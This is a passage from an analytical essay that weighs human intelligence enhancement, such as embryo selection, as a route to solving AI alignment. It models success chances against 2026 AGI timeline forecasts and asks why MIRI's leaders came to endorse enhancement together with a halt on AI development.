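Suppose, again with invented numbers, that adult enhancement has a 10% chance of working and repeated embryo selection has a 60% chance. Suppose also that enhanced people of either kind have a 30% chance of solving alignment if they have enough time. If AGI arrives late enough to give them that time, adult enhancement has a 3% chance of leading to a solution and embryo selection has an 18% chance.

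With AGI 15 years away, the crash programme for adults has about a 1.1% overall chance of success, and embryo selection has 2.6% even though it takes almost twice as long. With AGI 50 years away, the figures are 2.2% and 10%. Adult enhancement is more likely to succeed than embryo selection only if the median date for AGI is less than about eight years away, and in that case both chances are tiny.

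Raising the smallest of the three factors can increase the chance of success the most. For embryo selection with AGI five years away, that factor is time, and a long halt would multiply the chance by more than 200. For adult enhancement with AGI 50 years away, abolishing AI would only raise the chance from 2.2% to 3%, whereas a method twice as likely to work would double it. On Soares's 2021 forecast, a 22-year programme for adults had a 43% chance of finishing in time. Anyone who thought such a programme had only a 10% chance of producing a working method had more reason to worry about the biology than about when AGI would arrive.

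The three factors are not really independent. If alignment is harder than expected, the work takes longer and is more likely to fail. A later AGI date gives biologists more years to find a method that works. AI might also speed up the biology. One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy suggested that the last models before a pause could greatly help research on uploading. Governments would then have a reason to pause later, but would risk pausing too late.

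### Is it worth arriving ten years sooner?

Advocates of germline engineering think the work is worth speeding up even if AGI is likely to come soon. Suppose a plan would save the world in year 50, and extra effort moves it to year 40. The benefit is the chance that AGI would have arrived between years 40 and 50. At an annual hazard of 5%, that is 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about five percentage points. At 10%, which implies a median of less than seven years, it is still about one point.

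Short timelines do not make slow plans worthless. The gain is largest, at about eight points, when the hazard is near 2.2% and the median AGI date is about 31 years away. If AGI is much closer, it usually comes before year 40 anyway. If it is much further off, the plan usually succeeds whether or not anyone hurries.

The benefit is smaller when the plan is less certain to work. Multiplying five points by the 18% used above for embryo selection gives 0.9 points. It is also far from clear that anyone could save ten years. *The benefit of intervening sooner* acknowledges this and reports smaller benefits. At a 5% hazard, having the method in five years instead of ten cuts the risk by 2.3 points, and at a 3% hazard, having it in ten years instead of 15 cuts the risk by 3.1 points. Both figures assume that AGI would otherwise certainly bring ruin.

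Even so, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be a very large benefit from the work of so few people. Advocates argue that the third person working to speed up enhancement would add more than the 3,000th person working on AI safety. They also argue that if AGI is five years away, very little will help unless alignment is easy, so it makes sense to work on what would help if there is more time.

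By the same arithmetic, shortening the route by a year helps as much as lengthening the pause by a year. The better choice depends on which is easier, and nobody has good estimates of that.

Advocates of human enhancement hope it might also delay AGI. AI companies justify their work by promising abundance, and a credible plan to reach abundance through smarter people would weaken that argument. Advocates expect the delay to be small, which seems right, because companies competing for customers now are unlikely to wait for enhanced children to grow up.

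### Forecasts from 2027 to the 2050s

Forecasts made in 2026 of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, although the group urgently wants someone to.

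The forecasters had changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the chance of AI contributing that much by November at less than 4%.

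The later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts in April and May. The survey defined AGI as a system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, for at most five times what a person costs. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047.

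The 2050 date excludes the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, so it is too early as an overall estimate. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Someone with these views would give repeated embryo selection a little under a 40% chance of finishing before AGI, even without a pause. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, no route in the table has a realistic chance without a pause.

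Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* falls between these extremes. It puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, almost twice the previous estimate.

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Respondents to the experts' survey expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

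A good record over 18 months doesn't prove the last steps to AGI will be equally quick. In the debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen argued that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years, and that people trying to reduce the risk neglect plans that need longer. Advocates of germline engineering have since given two main reasons to doubt confident short timelines. First, AI learns from far more examples than people need and is worse at inventing good new concepts, which suggests it has mostly copied skills from human writing. Second, although AI speeds up coding, they do not think coding is what holds back the most important research.

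The mathematics of 2026 is a serious problem for the argument about copying, because nobody had written down proofs of the new results for an AI to copy. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 63% were complete solutions and that at least three were at the level of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching a huge number of cases. On 20 November, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics.

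An AI could still have built the proofs from human ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". The trick was already in his papers, so this is clearer evidence that AI can find new uses for a concept than that it can invent one. The results also provide little evidence about how many examples AI needs to learn something new.

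METR's estimate is harder to reconcile with the claim about research. If AI has already sped up Anthropic's overall progress a lot, then either coding was a bigger obstacle than the advocates thought or AI is helping with more than coding. The advocates can reply that AGI needs some idea that nobody is yet close to, and faster progress on existing methods would not refute that. But it is now harder to be confident that such an idea is missing.

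The advocates' conclusion is fairly modest. Their example of overconfidence is putting the chance that AGI arrives within 15 years above 80%. An 80% chance corresponds to a hazard of about 10% a year, at which a 25-year route has a 7% chance of finishing before AGI arrives and a 40-year route has a 1.5% chance. So someone could agree that people should not be that confident and still think the slow routes had little hope without a halt.

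People's confidence that AGI is near affects what they fund. Funders have repeatedly told one advocate that AGI is coming too soon for germline work to matter. Assuming the chance of AGI is the same in each 20-year period, a 40-year route has a 1% chance of finishing before AGI if they mean a 90% chance within 20 years, and a 36% chance if they mean 40%.

### Did short timelines cause MIRI's verdict?

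MIRI's leaders began to endorse enhancement in the same year that GPT-4 shortened some people's timelines at MIRI. If AGI dates alone had kept the leaders from supporting enhancement before, their support should have fallen, not risen, as the dates came closer. The chances of a 40-year route fall from 21% under Soares's 2021 forecast to 5% under the poll's median.

Time still mattered, because the endorsement depended on a halt, and a halt provides time. How long people have before AGI depends on how fast developers can build it and whether anybody can stop them. Yudkowsky mentioned both in his September 2021 chat, while explaining how AGI would spread from one developer to the next. He said he was assuming something like the current world because "I neither expect vast improvements, nor have very long timelines".

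Yudkowsky's disbelief in a halt fits the timing of the change better than AGI dates do. In the same chat, he said that even a handful of major governments could not prevent others from building AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. By 2023 he thought a halt enforced at some risk of nuclear war was at least worth asking for. That gave enhancement a purpose it had lacked when he expected a delay of at most two years.

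But his hopes of a halt rose only a little, and both he and MIRI still thought one very unlikely. With the poll's median of nine years to AGI, repeated embryo selection has about a 4% chance of finishing before AGI if there is no halt, and 86% if there is a 40-year one. Such a halt would have to be between 4% and 5% likely to add as much to the plan's chances as the possibility of AGI arriving late without one. Someone who thought it much less likely than that would have had almost as good a case for enhancement in 2022 as in 2024.

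MIRI's leaders may have thought a late AGI much less likely than a constant hazard implies. A slow route could then hardly finish without a halt, so even a small rise in their hope for one would matter a lot. MIRI did write in 2024 that AGI no longer seemed likely to be 30 or more years away. On this reading, enhancement stayed off the list both because MIRI expected AGI too soon and because it didn't believe a halt would happen. Alternatively, Yudkowsky's estimates may have hardly changed, and he may just have become more willing to say what he thought a sane world would do.

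*The benefit of intervening sooner* is evidence against giving the dates too much weight. It appeared in August 2022, while MIRI's leaders were silent on the subject. Its 5% hazard puts the median in the mid-2030s, less than 14 years after publication and earlier than Soares's forecast implies, but it still treats speeding up enhancement as well worth doing. People with similar dates could therefore reach different conclusions, which must have been due to other beliefs, such as how likely amplified people were to succeed.

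Confidence in ordinary researchers is one such belief. Dai and Muehlhauser already disagreed about it in the early 2010s, when neither was planning for AGI within a few years.

However, MIRI lost confidence about three years before the change, so that loss can't explain the change by itself. Its doubts seem to have spread in the meantime from one research programme to any attempt at alignment by unenhanced people. That would explain why Soares and Yudkowsky asked for enhancement as well as a halt, since someone who trusts today's researchers can ask for a halt and let them keep working on alignment.

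Hope for a halt best explains when MIRI's leaders spoke up, but the evidence is a single organisation changing its mind once, when several things changed together. They may also have become more optimistic about the biology, though the methods researchers had described to them by 2025 can't explain what Yudkowsky said in the spring of 2023 unless he already knew of similar ones. Since he was already optimistic about most of transhumanism in 2021, he may have favoured enhancement all along and seen no point in recommending it earlier.
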